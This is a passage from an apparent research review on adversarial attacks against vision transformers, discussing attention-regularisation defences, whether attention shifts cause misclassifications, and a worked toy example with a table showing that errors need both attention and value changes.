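Scores under attack rose by 8 to 11 points, and localisation improved by 8 to 13. Multiplying the term's weight by five removed most of the benefit and sharply reduced clean scores. Several other attacks left the defended model at similar levels, so the gain probably does not come from weakened gradients alone. Discouraging concentrated attention seems to help these models, although the mathematical argument does not explain why. It is unknown whether it would help an image classifier as much. A classifier trained this way should also have flatter attention maps, which would make the maps less useful to an attacker.

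### Cause or by-product

A wrong prediction can't change a rollout map directly, because the model computes all its attention matrices before it predicts a class. But the perturbation changes the tokens, and the changed tokens can shift the attention and separately mislead the classifier, in which case the attention shift would not be the cause of the error.

The detector results don't settle this, because Sun and colleagues counted only attacked images that the model misclassified and whose originals it had classified correctly. Testing two other groups of images would help show what the detector responds to. If it also rejected attacked images that the model still classified correctly, it would be responding to the perturbation. If it rejected clean images that the model misclassified, it would be responding to something associated with errors in general. Corrupted patches already show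 that rollout can change while the prediction stays correct.

Lovisotto and colleagues argue that misdirected attention is a source of vulnerability, and their attack supports this on some models. Rewarding attention to the patch clearly strengthened the attack on the ViT-Base with larger images, but not on the corresponding DeiT-Base. The role of attention probably varies between models as well as between attacks.

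A more direct test would be to record the attention matrices from the clean image and force the model to use them while it processes the attacked image. If the prediction became correct again, the error depended on the shift in attention. Using the attacked image's attention on the clean image would show whether the shift alone is enough to cause the error. None of the studies above reports such a test.

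Changing only the attention or only the content of a patch may not be enough to cause an error. Suppose a model's score for "dog" is $w v + (1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight on one patch, $v$ is that patch's value and the rest of the image has value 1. A negative score means an error. An attack that raises $w$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and lowers $v$ from 0 to −3 brings the score down from 0.99 to −1. Changing only $w$ gives 0.5, and changing only $v$ gives 0.96.

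| | Clean value, $v = 0$ | Attacked value, $v = -3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attention, $w = 0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Attacked attention, $w = 0.5$ | 0.50 | −1.00 |

An error occurs only when the shift in attention and the change in value happen together. Comparing attention maps from before and after the attack would clearly show the shift in attention but not the change in value, which matters just as much.
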